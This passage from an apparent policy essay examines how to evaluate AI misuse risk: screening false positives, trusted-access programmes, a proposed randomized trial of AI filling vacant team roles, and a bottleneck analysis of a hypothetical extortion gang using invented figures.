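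Even an accurate check would flag many innocent customers. Suppose 100 of a provider's million business accounts are hostile, and a check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 hostile accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. A second, independent check of the same quality, run only on the flagged accounts, would still flag 81 hostile accounts and about 100 innocent ones, and the provider would have examined about 10,000 innocent customers twice.

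Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) recommends that AI companies work with police and intelligence agencies to find accounts used for illicit activity, even if no single exchange breaks the rules. This is meant to catch work that request filters miss. But those agencies would help decide what counts as illicit, and in some of the 2026 surveillance cases, governments treated dissidents as suspects.

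Trusted-user programmes require more of fewer people. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person who oversees access, and it must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic concluded from its venom and toxin cases that filters alone can't allow beneficial research of this kind while preventing harm, because they can't reliably identify a user's intent. It sees trusted-user programmes as the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

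Some legitimate researchers will be left out. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for them, but the programme is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Governments may also influence who gets access. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners in June 2026 at the Trump administration's request. Restricted access could hardly work for translation or bookkeeping, which nearly every customer needs, so safeguards for those tasks would have to rely mostly on account history and basic customer checks.

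### An experiment with vacant positions

Researchers could test role substitution on lawful teams. Suppose each team has eight weeks and a fixed budget to publish a guidebook in three languages and deliver it to shops. In every team, people fill the positions of leader, writer and courier. The researchers assign whole teams at random to four groups, filling the translator, bookkeeper and buyer positions in some teams and leaving them vacant in others.

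| Group | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fully staffed | 6 | None |
| Short-staffed | 3 | None |
| AI-staffed | 3 | Fills the three vacant positions |
| Fully staffed with AI | 6 | Available to everyone |

In the AI-staffed teams, the AI must be able to act without waiting to be asked. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes a suitable arrangement, in which an AI agent has its own account, can take the initiative, and can be given the same access to chats and documents as a human colleague.

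The main outcome would be the share of teams that deliver a guidebook on time and have it accepted by an outside client who doesn't know which group produced it. Counting completed tasks could be misleading, because project failures often surfaced only at the end in the simulated software teams of *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (2026). The researchers should also record how many hours people spend supervising the AI. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) suggests that AI may produce more than teams can take in and evaluate, which it calls a "consumption bottleneck".

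A small pilot in *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (Caraeni, Shick and Lan, 2026) has already tried some of this. Three teams at a digital agency built the same web page over three two-week periods, one with AI planning, one with human planning and one with both. The rework rate was 14.2% with AI planning, 9.1% with human planning and 8.6% with both. When the client asked for a change partway through, the teams took 6.5, 3.8 and 3.2 hours respectively to recover. With only one team per method, the differences may have come from the teams themselves. A surprise change would still be a good addition to the guidebook project, because most jobs involve dealing with the unexpected.

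The project needs to last weeks because first impressions of an AI colleague can be wrong. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 17 student teams an AI teammate that either challenged their ideas or drew in quieter members. Teams whose AI drew in quieter members initially rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did, but rated it higher by the end of the five-week study.

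Any newcomer, human or AI, can disrupt a team, so the people who fill the three optional positions in the guidebook experiment should join their teams at the same time as the AI joins the others. *Super Mario Meets AI*, the laboratory study in which an AI member made teams do worse at a cooperative video game, randomly introduced new human players as well as AI ones. Columbia Business School reports that the AI didn't harm highly skilled teams.

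The result can be a single figure, the share of the missing staff's contribution that AI replaces:

(AI-staffed − short-staffed) ÷ (fully staffed − short-staffed).

If 20% of short-staffed teams, 70% of fully staffed teams and 55% of AI-staffed teams succeed, AI has replaced 70% of what the missing people would have added (35 of the 50 percentage points). The researchers should state in advance what would count against role substitution. A reasonable rule is to reject it for these positions if the whole 95% range for this figure lies below half. Finding that AI helps fully staffed teams as much as short-staffed ones would count against the narrower claim that AI matters most where positions are empty. The one-day Procter & Gamble experiment is some evidence for that claim, because a second person added much less once AI was available. If fully staffed teams do no better than short-staffed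 ones, the positions weren't needed and the comparison can't test role substitution.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a strict significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. With that threshold, about 45 teams per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 55%. The share replaced would still have a wide range, from roughly 35% to 105%. A clear failure would be easier to establish, because if only 25% of AI-staffed teams succeeded, the top of the range would be about 43%, which is below half.

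Four groups of 45 teams would need 810 people, whose wages would come to about $3.9 million at 20 hours a week and $30 an hour. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) warns that the cost and slowness of such studies limit their use in ongoing assessments. A developer couldn't repeat this trial for every model, but running it once could help establish whether cheaper tests predict how well AI fills a position.

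The researchers would also have to use the same AI throughout. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) added a newly released model halfway through the study, although only 11% of participants used it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that people in a group without AI may use it after hours, which would probably make the AI look less useful than it is. Guidebook teams don't have to hide from the police, so a good result would be evidence that AI can fill these positions, but not that a secret group could find and keep the three people it still needs.

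### Using both methods on one group

A role-based assessment can identify the bottleneck that remains after AI has filled the positions it can, and a task-based test can then show whether AI gets the group past it. The table applies this to the invented extortion gang, with made-up figures for how many victims the gang can handle each month in each part of the work.

| Work | Without AI | With AI in the desk positions |
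|---|---|---|
| Studying possible victims | 4 | 40 |
| Breaking in | 10 | 10 |
| Negotiating | 2 | 20 |
| Moving the money | 8 | 8 |
| Whole gang | 2 | 8 |

The gang can handle only as many victims as its slowest position allows. Without AI in the desk positions, a model that raised break-ins from 10 to 100 would do well on a hacking test but leave the gang at two victims a month. Once AI fills those positions, the limit is the person who moves the money. If the gang found a second person to do this and could handle 16 payments, the limit would become the 10 break-ins. A hacking test would then be worth running, because AI that doubled the number of break-ins would raise the gang's total from 10 to 16.

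The combined procedure has five steps.

1. Specify the organisation and what it wants to achieve.
2. Grade its positions and estimate what it could do with AI in them.
3. Find the step or position that now limits the result.
4. If AI might do that work, test it, and let the participants use AI for the supporting work as well.
5. Recalculate, and repeat the procedure for the next bottleneck.

Step 4 would change how developers run trials, because a participant who has AI to keep records and plan the week may get further with the hard step than one who can use AI only to ask questions about it. If AI can't do the limiting work, the assessment points to safeguards outside the AI company. For the gang in the table, a filter that blocked every request for help with break-ins would change nothing, because its members already manage ten a month without AI and can move the money from only eight.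 If banks spotted and stopped three-quarters of the payments, the gang could collect from only two victims a month.

An analyst using this procedure may misjudge a position and test the wrong step. For weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, developers should therefore keep testing the hard step even when the group they have in mind lacks the staff to use the answer, because another group may already have that staff.
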